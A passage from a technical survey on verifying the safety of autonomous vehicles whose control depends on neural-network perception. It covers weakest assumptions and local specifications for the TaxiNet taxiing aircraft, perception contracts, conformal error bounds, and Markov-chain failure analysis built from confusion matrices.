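| 15 | 45 | 43 | 2,151 | 0.14 | 13.3 |
| 31 | 93 | 91 | 8,919 | 0.40 | 31.1 |
| 51 | 153 | 151 | 23,859 | 2.9 | 45.2 |
| 101 | 303 | 301 | 92,709 | 81.5 | 132.4 |

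The assumption always has two states fewer than there are possible estimates, so it grows linearly with their number. The model of the controller and dynamics grows roughly with the square of that number, because it represents pairs of actual and estimated values. Computation time grows even faster, increasing 28-fold between the last two rows while the model becomes about four times as large.

The table omits network size and pixel count because the method uses neither, which is its main advantage over direct analysis. The amount of computation depends on the number of states and estimates, and a vehicle with more state variables would have many more of both. If the computation becomes too large, Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest merging outputs that the controller treats alike. In the coarsest taxiing model, the nine estimates would merge into three groups, one for each command.

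The table shows the computing resources each model needs, but it does not show that a finer model is more accurate. The sizes are consistent with an aircraft that still moves by at most one position class per step. With 101 classes, each about 16 centimetres wide, such a model would describe an aircraft that drifts sideways very slowly unless the modeller also shortened the time step.

### The premise that remains unproved

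The second premise of the assume-guarantee rule, that the real perception module satisfies the assumption, still has to be shown. Păsăreanu and colleagues say that checking it formally is infeasible, for the same reasons that make direct analysis hard. Local specifications do not remove the difficulty, because proving even one would require defining all the images it covers.

For TaxiNet, the premise is both unproved and false. The study lists how often one version of the network confuses one position class with another, and one heading class with another. Multiplying these rates, as the study's probabilistic model does, gives the share of estimates that are fully correct and the share that are safe.

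| Actual | Safe commands | Allowed estimates | Fully correct | Allowed by the local specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| centre, heading straight | any | 9 | 64.9% | 100% |
| centre, heading left | straight, right | 6 | 92.1% | 99.8% |
| centre, heading right | straight, left | 6 | 49.6% | 89.6% |
| left of centre, heading straight | straight, right | 6 | 21.5% | 98.6% |
| left of centre, heading left | right | 3 | 30.5% | 97.1% |
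| right of centre, heading straight | straight, left | 6 | 40.6% | 87.9% |
| right of centre, heading right | left | 3 | 31.1% | 74.3% |

In the last row, about one estimate in four is forbidden, and a single misread image on the centre line can bring the aircraft into that state. By the theorem, the system with this network is unsafe in the model. The worst-case method therefore cannot prove this aircraft safe unless something enforces the assumption during operation.

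### Requirements and tests

The method still gives engineers a statement of what the network has to do, which they usually lack. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, note that ordinary software engineering also bases unit tests and modular design on specifications, and that machine-learning modules come without them. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner uses the local specifications to help elicit requirements for the network.

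The specifications also provide a criterion for testing the network, although passing such tests does not prove the premise. A tester takes an image with a known actual state and checks whether the estimate is in the allowed set, rather than whether it is correct. The two criteria can rank the network's weaknesses differently. TaxiNet is least accurate when the aircraft is left of centre and heading straight, where only 21.5 per cent of its estimates are correct, but nearly all of its errors there are harmless. It does worst against the local specification when the aircraft is right of centre and heading right, so engineers should collect more training images for that state first.

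Păsăreanu and colleagues also propose testing sequences of images against the assumption over estimates, which requires no labels. The sequences would have to come from runs in which the network's own estimates steered the aircraft. Suppose instead that a pilot keeps the aircraft on the centre line while a camera records, and the network misreads one image as "left of centre, heading straight". Under the assumption, the aircraft then turns right, but in the recording it stays on the centre line. The next estimate, "centre, heading straight", is therefore correct for the recorded image but violates the assumption.

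The specifications cover only safety. A network that keeps outputting "centre, heading straight" when the aircraft is left of centre and heading straight meets the specification for that state, even though the aircraft never returns to the line. The specifications also depend on the controller, so if engineers change its commands, they have to recompute the allowed estimates and repeat the tests.

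Other researchers have designed test scores that account for safety without deriving them from a model of the controller. *EPSM* (2025) proposes a score that combines the risks from object-detection and lane-detection errors. On a dataset of simulated accidents, the score identified critical errors that the usual accuracy measures missed. Such a score can be used when the controller is too complex for model checking, but a good score does not imply that the vehicle is safe.

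### Deriving an error rate from a safety objective

A requirement that forbids certain errors outright may be impossible for any real network to meet. Aviation rules limit how often a failure may occur, and *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a network requirement from such a limit. Its example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. The safety assessment allows the detector to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations.

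The detector examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches and confirms a sign if it finds one in at least six of them. It therefore fails when it misses the sign in seven or more. If each image is missed independently with probability p, the probability of failure is

P(fail) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12.

The failure probability reaches the limit at p ≈ 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives a failure probability of about 5 in 100,000. A detector that misses one image in ten may therefore be good enough, which is not obvious from the safety objective. Pai calculates that checking the rate requires at least 26,393 independent test images. With that many, the probability that the measured rate differs from the true rate by more than 0.012 is at most 1 in 1,000.

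The weak point of the per-image requirement is its assumption that misses are independent. Successive images of the same sign look alike, so misses tend to occur together. Suppose the detector misses all 12 images of one sign in ten, perhaps because of glare, and finds the remaining signs in every image. Its miss rate per image is exactly 0.1, yet it fails on 10 per cent of signs, 500 times the limit of 2 in 10,000. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and argues that the assumption is acceptable for setting the requirement but not for verifying it. Meeting the per-image figure therefore does not show that the system is safe, and engineers must also test the detector on real image sequences against the original limit.

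### Training on the consequences of errors

Local specifications could also change how engineers train a network. Ordinary training penalises every departure from the correct answer. A relaxed objective would penalise only estimates outside the allowed set, which might leave the network more freedom to avoid dangerous errors. Păsăreanu and colleagues proposed this and left it to future work.

In *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024) tested a related approach that uses safety requirements to train an object detector instead of computing an assumption. They ran the detector in the loop with a simulated car and scored each run by four rules: avoid collisions, keep enough distance, do not brake unnecessarily and keep making progress. The collision score is the square of the car's speed at impact, so faster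 crashes count for more. The training then penalised wrong detections according to the violations that followed. As in the optimistic stage above, they first showed that their controller breaks none of the four rules when perception is perfect, provided, among other conditions, that no new object appears ahead within a time step.

They compared this detector with one trained only to match the correct detections, in a simulated town that neither had seen in this training. In clear weather, the total violation score was 76.46 for the rule-trained detector and 105.61 for the other. In fog, which was absent from the training, the scores were 129.37 and 479.31.

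The accuracy figures suggest why. For objects ahead in the car's own lane, which determine the violation scores, accuracy in clear weather was 84 per cent with the rules and 54 per cent without. For all other objects, it was 58 per cent with the rules and 66 per cent without. Training with the rules had shifted the detector's errors towards objects that mattered less, as a relaxed objective should.

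These results are from simulation, and the study gives one score per setting, with no measure of variation between training runs. The rule-trained detector also still caused collisions. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) likewise reports fewer collisions after fine-tuning that gives more weight to dangerous errors, such as overestimating the distance to a truck. It fine-tuned end-to-end driving models, whose perception and planning are trained together. Unlike a weakest assumption, neither method identifies which errors the vehicle can tolerate.

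## How much perception error can a continuous controller tolerate?

When a vehicle has a few position classes and three commands, the weakest assumption about perception is a finite list of the estimates the vehicle can tolerate. Most controllers instead compute a steering angle from real-valued estimates, which are infinitely many and cannot be listed. Engineers then describe the tolerable errors with formulas, the simplest of which limits the distance between the estimate and the true value.

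### A worked example in one dimension

Let x be a vehicle's distance in metres from the centre line, positive to the right and negative to the left. The perception module reports x + e, where the error e is at most E in either direction. At each step, the controller moves the vehicle back by a fraction k of the reported distance, so the next position is

x′ = x − k(x + e) = (1 − k)x − ke.

The vehicle must stay within L metres of the line. A set of states is invariant if a vehicle that starts in the set never leaves it, so the question is how large E can be while the band |x| ≤ L remains invariant. For k between 0 and 1, the worst case is a vehicle at the edge of the band with an error that makes it seem closer to the line. The next position then satisfies

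|x′| ≤ (1 − k)L + kE,

and the right-hand side is at most L exactly when E ≤ L.

For k between 0 and 1, the limit on E does not depend on k. If the vehicle is L metres off the line and the module reports zero, the controller makes no correction, whatever the value of k. For k between 1 and 2, the limit is lower because the vehicle overshoots the line. E can then be at most L(2 − k)/k, which is L/3 for k = 1.5.

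Now add a disturbance, such as wind, that pushes the vehicle by up to D metres per step. For k between 0 and 1 the condition becomes (1 − k)L + kE + D ≤ L, or

E ≤ L − D/k.

With L = 8 and D = 0.5, the tolerable error falls from 8 metres to 5.5 for k = 0.2 and to 3 for k = 0.1. If k is below 0.0625, the wind can push the vehicle out of the band even with perfect perception. A stronger reaction does help here, because the vehicle drifts less before the correction balances the wind.

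A single limit for all positions is stricter than necessary. The largest tolerable error at a distance |x| from the line is (L − D − (1 − k)|x|)/k. For k = 0.2, this is 5.5 metres at the edge of the band, 21.5 metres halfway to the edge and 37.5 metres on the line.

### The two conditions on a perception contract

A perception contract uses this freedom. It is a rule M that gives each state x a set M(x) of allowed estimates. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it by two conditions:

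- Conformance: in every state and every environmental condition under study, the real module's estimate lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the loop meets its requirement even if each estimate is an arbitrary member of M(x).

Together, the conditions prove that the real loop is safe, because the correctness proof then covers every move the real vehicle can make. The states under study must include every state the real vehicle can reach. Li and colleagues point out that a very crude overestimate of these states is enough, so the proof does not have to presuppose its conclusion.

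Correctness is easiest to check with an invariant set. A contract preserves the set if, from every state in the set, every estimate the contract allows leads to a next state in the set. This condition covers a single step, and applying it repeatedly covers runs of any length. In the example above, the largest contract that preserves the band allows every estimate x̂ for which |x − kx̂| ≤ L − D. This contract is the continuous counterpart of a weakest assumption, except that it depends on which invariant set the engineers chose.

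The choice of safety condition can greatly change how much perception error is allowed. Control engineers often prove safety by showing that the vehicle never moves further from the line. Without wind, this stricter condition allows an error no larger than the vehicle's distance from the line, |x|, so a vehicle one centimetre away needs an estimate accurate to one centimetre. Requiring only that the vehicle stay within the band |x| ≤ 8 would allow an error of almost 40 metres at the same position.

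### Lane keeping

Hsieh, Li and colleagues published this approach in 2022 in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, before the name "perception contract" came into use. They tested it on a simulated electric car that keeps its lane at 2.8 metres per second. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in 512 by 256 pixel images, and other software uses the markings to calculate the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading error. The Stanley controller, a standard steering rule, uses these two numbers to steer the car.

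The study covers states within 1.2 metres of the lane centre and 15 degrees of the lane's direction. Hsieh and colleagues divided them into cells and built the contract separately for each cell:

1. Run the perception module on labelled images from the cell, and fit a linear function that predicts its average estimate from the actual. This accounts for any constant bias in the module.
2. Use the prediction as the centre of a disc of allowed estimates.
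3. With an optimisation program, find the shortest distance from the centre to an estimate that would break the invariant from some state in the cell. Make the radius of the disc slightly smaller than this distance.

The images determine where the disc lies and the safety requirement determines its size, so the contract meets the correctness condition by construction. The team also inserted the contract into the controller's C code and verified the result with CBMC, a program-checking tool.

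To measure conformance, the team took at least 300 test images for each cell and calculated the share whose estimates fell inside the disc. With this many images, Hoeffding's inequality gives 90 per cent confidence that the true share is no more than 6.2 percentage points below the measured one.

With the finest division, into 160 cells, the share exceeded 90 per cent in several cells, but it was close to zero near the lane centre, where the car is safest. This was because the invariant required that a combined measure of distance and heading error never increase, so a car that was already centred and aligned needed an almost exact estimate, as in the one-dimensional example.

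Hsieh and colleagues then replaced this invariant with one that only requires the combined measure to stay below 1.27. The low shares at the lane centre disappeared, but low shares remained in the cells where the car is far to one side and heading further away, which are the states that are actually dangerous. A farm robot that drives between crop rows, with a different network and dynamics, showed the same pattern under the original type of invariant.

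The shares also depend on the range of conditions. They rose when the test images showed only two-lane roads instead of roads with two, four and six lanes, because the estimates varied less. Even a share of 90 per cent in every cell would not mean that the car is safe with probability 0.9. Hsieh and colleagues warn against this interpretation because the share, like overall accuracy, depends on which states the test images show.

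### Learning a contract from counterexamples

A disc is a simple shape, and the estimates that preserve an invariant may form a more complicated set. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, search for a logical formula that describes such a set. Their method alternates between two programs:

- A learner receives pairs of actuals and estimates, each labelled as allowed or forbidden, and builds a decision tree that separates them. At first it receives only allowed pairs, which come from running the real module on training images.
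- A checker searches for a pair that satisfies the learner's formula but breaks the invariant. If it finds one, the learner adds the pair to its data as forbidden and builds a new tree.

The procedure ends when the checker finds no more such pairs. The final formula covers the module's behaviour on the training images and preserves the invariant. In one contract for the lane-keeping car, if y + θ + d + ψ ≥ 0.163, then y + θ − ψ ≥ 0.859 and y + θ + d + ψ < 0.415; otherwise θ + ψ < 0.132. Here y and θ are the actual distance and heading, and d and ψ are their estimates. Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write such a formula by hand, even after looking at hundreds of images.

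The earlier lane-keeping study used a compromise between the two invariants. The combined error must not increase while it is above a threshold, but it may vary freely below it. With a threshold of 1, there were no unsafe estimates close to the lane centre on the training images.

In some other regions, the module had produced unsafe estimates for training images, mostly when the car was near the edge of the lane and facing outwards. Astorga and colleagues built contracts for these regions from the safe images alone. Such a contract meets the correctness condition, but the real module is known to violate the contract, so it does not prove the car safe there. It is useful mainly as a specification for a better network.

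The checker uses approximate arithmetic and sometimes returns counterexamples that the formula already excludes. When it returned only these false counterexamples, the team accepted the contract, though they acknowledge that this is not strictly a proof.

### Automated landing

Li and colleagues, in contrast, take the size of the allowed sets from data. They fit the centre of M(x) to the module's average estimates and choose a radius, which also varies with the state, so that a given share of the samples falls inside. This does not ensure correctness, so they check it afterwards by reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state the system can reach at each time step. Their algorithm, DaRePC, then does one of three things:

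- If the reachable sets stay within the requirement, it accepts the contract.
- If a reachable set lies entirely outside the requirement at some time, it reports the starting states and conditions as a counterexample.
- If a set lies partly outside, it splits the starting states, removes environmental conditions under which perception is poor, learns a new contract and repeats the check.

They applied it to a prototype system for landing an aircraft by camera. A network locates key points on the runway, and a geometric algorithm calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from them. The aircraft has to stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the touchdown point. The environment has two parameters, the intensity of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

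For a small set of starting positions, DaRePC accepted a contract after 12 refinements, and 92.4 per cent of the sampled estimates conformed to it. It removed a region of nearly normal ambient light where sun glare hid the key points, but kept a darker region where the sun made up for the weak ambient light, so the conditions it kept do not form a simple range. For a larger set of starting positions, it returned a counterexample, and all 30 landings simulated from the counterexample's states and conditions violated the requirement.

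Li and colleagues also simulated 30 landings from the smaller set under the accepted conditions. All 30 met the requirement, and 98.6 per cent of about 30,000 estimates conformed. Eight of ten landings under the removed conditions failed.

The safety theorem does not cover the 30 successful landings, because it requires every estimate to satisfy the contract. Each landing had about 1,000 estimates, of which about 14 on average fell outside the contract. If these misses were independent, only about one landing in a million would have none. In one of the 30 landings, the aircraft left the computed reachable sets but still met the requirement. In the other 29 it stayed inside, probably because one stray estimate moves the aircraft only slightly before later estimates correct it, which the contract does not account for.

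A second case study, on a racing drone, shows an even larger gap between theorem and experiment. Perception was so sensitive to fog and darkness that the team aimed for only 70 per cent conformance, and the accepted contract reached 72.4 per cent. All 20 simulated flights under the accepted conditions stayed within the reachable sets, while 19 of 20 flights under other conditions failed. These simulations, rather than the proof, are the evidence that the accepted conditions predict success well.

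A smaller weakness of the conformance figures is that DaRePC fits the contract to the same samples it uses to calculate conformance, whereas Hoeffding's inequality assumes the contract was fixed before sampling. The effect is probably small for the landing system, which has 40,000 samples.

Two later methods extend these contracts. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) also proves that the vehicle converges to its intended path, and uses this result to find the conditions under which the vehicle may operate. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2024) computes a set of possible actual values for each estimate, an approach suited to checks during operation.

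### Conformal prediction

A share of conforming images does not give the probability that a whole run is safe. Conformal prediction can supply such a probability by treating each run as one sample. Suppose engineers record nine runs and write down the largest perception error in each, in metres:

0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 2.6.

The largest error in a tenth run under the same conditions is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten values. It exceeds 1.5 metres, the eighth value in the list, only if it ranks ninth or tenth, a probability of 2 in 10. The engineers can therefore say with 80 per cent confidence that the error will stay within 1.5 metres throughout the new run, without knowing how the errors are distributed.

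In general, if there are N recorded runs and the permitted probability of failure is α, the bound is the value with rank

⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 90 per cent confidence, the nine runs give rank 9 and a bound of 2.6 metres. For 95 per cent, the rank is 10, which is more than the number of recorded runs, so there is no finite bound. At least 19 runs are necessary for that confidence.

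The method requires the recorded and new runs to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent runs from the same distribution satisfy this condition.

### From an error bound to a set of reachable states

Reachability analysis uses the bound as the range of possible perception errors. For example, if the one-dimensional vehicle has k = 0.2, no wind, and a start within 1 metre of the line, then with errors of up to 1.5 metres its next position is within 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.1 metres of the line. After two steps it is within 1.18 metres, and this limit approaches 1.5 metres as the steps continue.

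This worst-case calculation makes no assumption about which errors within the range are likely. If the error bound holds throughout a run, the vehicle stays within the computed reachable sets. An error bound with 80 per cent confidence therefore gives reachable sets with at least 80 per cent confidence.

A single bound on perception error for the whole run is often much too loose. One difficult moment, such as a second of glare, determines the bound for every step, including those where the network is accurate. Large errors also widen the reachable set, and the next step starts from that wider set.

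One alternative is to calculate a separate bound for each time step, with the confidence level covering all steps together. The chance that at least one bound fails is no more than the sum of their separate chances of failing, a rule called the union bound. Limiting each step's failure probability to α/T therefore keeps the overall failure probability over T steps to at most α. For 95 per cent confidence over 90 steps, the limit is 1 in 1,800 per step. A finite bound then requires at least 1,799 recorded runs, and with exactly that number it equals the largest error recorded at that step.

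Cleaveland and colleagues lessened this problem in 2024 by weighting the error at each time step and scoring each run by its largest weighted error. The bound can then vary over time without dividing the confidence among the steps. This method works well if difficult moments occur at similar times in every run.

### Bounds that depend on the state

Perception errors often depend more on the vehicle's state than on how long it has been moving. Images blur at high speed, and a laser scanner may lose beams at certain angles to a wall. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) therefore divide the state space into M regions. For each region, they take the largest error in each run while the vehicle was there, and use these errors to calculate a bound with a failure probability of α/M.

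The union bound now applies to regions instead of time steps. With seven regions and 95 per cent overall confidence, each region's bound may fail with probability 1 in 140, so 139 runs are enough for a finite bound. With more regions, the bounds can follow the errors more closely, but each region gets a smaller share of α, which raises its bound.

The February 2025 study placed the boundaries using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best divisions found so far. The algorithm's score favours divisions with small bounds in frequently visited regions and at early steps, because an early error has more time to widen the reachable sets. The team chose the boundaries with 500 runs and calculated the bounds from 1,500 others, so the search could not make the bounds look better than they were.

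The test problem was Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car must first roll back to gain enough speed to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from a grey image of 400 by 600 pixels, while the controller receives the exact speed. The analysis covers 90 steps with 95 per cent confidence. With one bound for all states, the largest reachable set measured 0.939 on a track 1.8 units long, which barely narrows down the car's position. The time-based method reduced it to 0.225, and using seven regions reduced it to 0.115.

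The position of the boundaries mattered as much as their number. With five regions, the largest set was 0.520 when the regions were equal in size and 0.163 when the genetic algorithm placed them.

### Merging branches

State-dependent bounds slow the reachability analysis. When a reachable set extends across the boundary between two regions, a different error bound applies on each side. The tool, Verisig, then splits the calculation into branches and follows each separately. The branches can split again at later steps, and many overlap.

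Waite and colleagues removed a branch when another branch contained it completely. On Mountain Car with seven regions, this cut the average computing time from 11,605 to 5,249 seconds without enlarging the reachable sets. A more aggressive version took 3,096 seconds but increased the size of the largest set from 0.115 to 0.154. The time-based method, which creates no branches at region boundaries, took 1,044 seconds.

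The follow-up by Geng, Waite and colleagues (December 2025), *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, also merges branches that do not contain each other. When the number of branches exceeds a limit, the algorithm groups those with nearby centres and replaces each group with one set that encloses all its members. This is safe because the new set includes every state in the old ones, but it may also include states the vehicle cannot reach.

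The test used a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a turn using a LiDAR scanner. Its controller always steers fully left or fully right, so most branches come from uncertainty about which way it steers, not from region boundaries. The table below shows how the results change with the limit.

| Maximum branches | Total area of reachable sets | Guaranteed distance from the wall | Computing time |
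|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.885 m² | 8.99 cm | 49.3 hours |
| 50 | 3.063 m² | 19.92 cm | 73.7 hours |
| 100 | 2.614 m² | 20.95 cm | 109.4 hours |
| 300 | 2.456 m² | 20.95 cm | 212.5 hours |
| 500 | 2.446 m² | 20.95 cm | 335.8 hours |

Allowing more than 100 branches does not improve the guaranteed distance. The car comes closest to the wall just after the corner, before there are many branches, and merging mainly affects the later part of the run. An engineer who only needs to rule out a collision could therefore save much computing time.

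### How much the state-dependent bounds gain

The December study also allows the regions to have different failure probabilities, as long as these add up to α. Giving a larger share of α to a region with large errors can lower its bound considerably, while the smaller shares left for other regions raise their bounds only slightly. On the racing car, this reduced the total area in every comparison, but only by 0.5 to 2 per cent. On Mountain Car with seven regions, it made almost no difference.

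The comparison with the time-based method gives a more mixed result than the February study. For each method, the table shows the version with the smallest total size.

| Problem and method | Total size of reachable sets | Computing time | Test runs within the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, time-based | 5.508 | 48.4 hours | 94.2% |
| Mountain Car, seven regions | 4.360 | 256.0 hours | 95.2% |
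| Racing car, time-based | 2.469 m² | 195.5 hours | 94.6% |
| Racing car, nine regions | 2.456 m² | 212.5 hours | 97.5% |

On Mountain Car, the state-dependent bounds reduced the total size by 21 per cent but took five times as long. The advantage in the largest set was smaller than before because Geng and colleagues used more runs to tune the time-based method, which cut its largest set from 0.225 to 0.177. On the racing car, the total area differed by only 0.5 per cent, and the guaranteed distance from the wall increased from 19.82 to 20.95 centimetres.

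The last column gives the share of 2,000 separate test runs in which the error stayed within the bounds at every step. The values slightly below 95 per cent are within the expected sampling variation. For the racing car, the share was 97.5 per cent, so the union bound over nine regions was probably looser than necessary, and a better way of combining the regions could shrink the sets further.

### Which runs the guarantee covers

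Conformal prediction assumes exchangeable data, but successive errors in a closed loop are not exchangeable because each estimate influences the next image. Both 2025 studies therefore treat a complete run as one sample. They draw the starting states independently from one distribution and use the same controller, acting on the network's own estimates, in every run. The runs are then exchangeable no matter how the errors within each run depend on each other.

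The recorded runs must therefore come from the loop being verified. As with the sequence tests described earlier, recordings of a pilot steering are unsuitable because they leave out the positions the aircraft would reach through the network's own mistakes. Changing the controller causes the same problem, even if the network stays the same. Waite and colleagues leave for future work both the use of data from other controllers and the move from simulation to a real vehicle. The December study still requires runs with the same controller.

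New weather or lighting can also break the assumption, a problem known as distribution shift. In the Mountain Car experiments, the network was trained on images with varying contrast but no blur, while all the recorded runs had blurred images. The bounds remained valid because the calibration and test runs had the same blur. This shows that conformal prediction can bound a network's errors outside its training conditions, but not that the bounds would still hold if conditions changed after calibration.

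Perception contracts avoid the problem in principle, because a contract that holds in every state under study holds wherever the loop takes the vehicle. In practice, the evidence for conformance depends on which states the engineers sample. Li and colleagues found higher conformance in their simulated landings than in the samples used to build the contract, but it could also be lower. For the drone, they sampled along the planned flight path because its position estimate also depends on earlier images. Astorga and colleagues attach no probability to their contracts, but they report that the contracts generalised well when tested on images from closed-loop runs.

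The confidence level of a conformal bound is an average over starting states, even when the bound's assumptions hold. If the error exceeded the bound in every run from 4 per cent of the starting positions and in no other run, the 95 per cent guarantee would still hold, but it would give no assurance about a vehicle that starts in one of those positions. The guarantee also covers only runs of the analysed length, which is five seconds for the racing car.

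Much higher confidence requires many more runs. The no-entry-sign detector described earlier is allowed to fail in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. If α is set to this rate, a finite conformal bound requires at least 4,999 recorded runs, or 44,999 if nine regions share α equally. With exactly the minimum number of runs, the bound in each region would be the largest error recorded there.

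## How likely is the loop to fail, given measured error rates?

An error bound has to cover the largest errors, however rare, and a perception contract proves safety only if every estimate satisfies it. Both methods may therefore fail for a network that occasionally makes a dangerous mistake. Engineers can still use a table of measured error rates to calculate how often such mistakes will put the vehicle in danger.

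Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) did this for the taxiing aircraft in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*. Their model replaces the camera and TaxiNet with a map α, called the probabilistic abstraction, which gives each actual state a probability distribution over the network's estimates. Here α(s, ŝ) is the probability that the network returns ŝ when the camera records a random image from state s. The map, the controller and the dynamics together form a discrete-time Markov chain.

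### From test images to probabilities

The data for α come from a confusion matrix, which counts how often the network reported each true class as each class. Developers routinely produce one when they test a classifier. For TaxiNet's heading estimate, the 11,108 test images give these counts:

| Actual heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
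| left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability. When the aircraft is heading straight, the network classifies its heading correctly with probability 4,748/7,035 = 0.675. It outputs "left" with probability 0.304 and "right" with probability 0.021.

Each row has its own total, so these probabilities, unlike the overall heading accuracy of 70 per cent, do not depend on the mix of states in the test set.

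A second matrix covers position. The controller treats "left" and "far left" alike, and "right" and "far right" alike, so the table below combines each pair.

| Actual position | Reported left or far left | Reported centre | Reported right or far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| far left | 0.618 | 0.382 | 0 |
| left | 0.372 | 0.627 | 0.001 |
| centre | 0.010 | 0.842 | 0.148 |
| right | 0.001 | 0.339 | 0.660 |
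| far right | 0 | 0.240 | 0.760 |

The network mistook one side of the taxiway for the other in only eight images. Its most common error was to report an aircraft on either side as being in the centre. It also recognised left headings much better than right ones, which Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest may be due to the camera's position.

With five position classes and three heading classes, the full tables have 25 + 9 = 34 entries. A much larger network or a camera with more pixels would not add entries, because the method only compares the network's outputs with the true states. The difficulty is instead in collecting enough labelled images from every state.

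### Two steps by hand

The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. If the estimated position is "centre", the controller steers against the estimated heading. If the estimate is "left", it turns right, unless the estimated heading is already to the right, in which case it goes straight. The rule for "right" is the mirror image. The probabilities of the three commands are therefore

- straight: 0.842 × 0.675 + 0.010 × 0.021 + 0.148 × 0.304 ≈ 0.614;
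- right: 0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × (0.675 + 0.304) ≈ 0.266;
- left: 0.842 × 0.021 + 0.148 × (0.675 + 0.021) ≈ 0.121.

As in the worst-case model, no single command is dangerous here, but after one right turn the aircraft is right of centre and heading right, and another takes it past the permitted 35 degrees. The controller makes that second turn if the network reports "centre, heading left", or if it places the aircraft on the left and misses the right heading:

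0.339 × 0.107 + 0.001 × (0.377 + 0.107) ≈ 0.0368.

Two right turns in a row thus have probability 0.266 × 0.0368 ≈ 0.0098.

Two left turns lead to the same kind of error on the other side but are far less likely. After the first, the aircraft is left of centre and heading left. The controller turns left again only if the network outputs "right of centre, heading straight", which has probability 0.001 × 0.043. The whole sequence has probability of about 5 in a million. The chance of a heading error within two steps is therefore about 0.0098, nearly all of it from turning right twice.

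Such a calculation also shows which mistakes are worth fixing. If retraining halved the rate at which the network reports a straight heading as "left", from 0.304 to 0.152, the risk over two steps would fall from 0.0098 to about 0.0051. Halving the rate at which it reports a left heading as "straight" would barely change the risk.

Every product above is a position rate times a heading rate, which assumes that the two errors are independent for a given actual state. They may not be, because a blurred image can spoil both estimates. Even if both tables are exactly right for these states, the two-step risk could be from 0 to about 0.034, depending on which errors coincide. For example, the risk is zero if the false reports of "heading left" in the second step always come with the correct position, because the controller then goes straight.

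Păsăreanu and colleagues made this assumption to keep the model simple, and they note that a single confusion matrix for position and heading would be more precise. That matrix would have 225 entries instead of 34, and engineers would need enough test images for each of the 15 combined states.

### How the model checker extends the calculation

Longer runs have too many command sequences to list. With three commands per step, 29 steps allow about 69 trillion. A model checker avoids listing them by working backwards from the error. Let xₙ(s) be the probability of reaching the error state within n steps from state s. It is 1 if s is the error state. For every other state, x₀(s) = 0 and

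xₙ(s) = Σ P(s, s′) xₙ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′ and P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′. Each round uses only the results of the previous one. The aircraft can reach 13 combinations of position and heading, so 29 rounds require 13 sums each.

Păsăreanu and colleagues wrote the loop as a short program for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. Each turn of the loop goes through the position estimate, the heading estimate, the command and the aircraft's movement. With the horizon set to 30, a query took less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop.

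They show the failure probabilities as curves. The published code gives these values:

| Movements of the aircraft | Off the taxiway | Heading error | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.026 |
| 10 | 0.079 | 0.096 | 0.175 |
| 29 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.47 |

The last row corresponds to a horizon of 30, because the program's step counter starts at 1 and so allows 29 movements. The probabilities of the two kinds of failure can be added because the model stops at the first failure. Leaving the taxiway takes at least three movements, since the aircraft first has to pass through the two classes on one side.

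After the first few steps, about 2.3 per cent of the aircraft still on course fail at each further step. With no limit on the number of steps, the probability of failure would be 1, because every state has some path to an error. In practice a short horizon is enough, because the system steers only between successive waypoints set by a separate planner.

The same calculation shows that more than 99 per cent of departures from the taxiway are over the right-hand edge. The network often reports a straight heading as "left", which makes the controller turn right. The network then recognises the resulting right heading only about half the time. The overall accuracy would not have revealed either mistake, but engineers could address both with more training images.

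A failure probability of nearly one half is far too high for any aircraft, but the system was an early experiment and the model of its movement is coarse. The industrial partner cared more about trends than exact values, and was retraining the network in response to the confusion matrices.

### Which detection errors matter to a car

A driving system has to recognise objects as well as estimate its own position. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray had already built Markov chains from confusion matrices for object recognition in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021). For each state of the car, they add up the probabilities of all reports that lead the controller to the same next state. Their example is a car that must stop before a crossing if a pedestrian is waiting there, and must not stop otherwise.

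The network reports "pedestrian", "object" or "empty". In one of their matrices, it reports a pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as an object with probability 2/15 and as nothing with probability 3/15. Suppose the car approaches at 10 cells per step, can slow down by one cell per step each time, and has just enough room to stop. It then has to brake at every step. Both "pedestrian" and "object" make it brake, but for an object it continues at one cell per step. The last report therefore has to be correct, while the nine before it only have to differ from "empty". The probability of stopping in time is

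(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.089,

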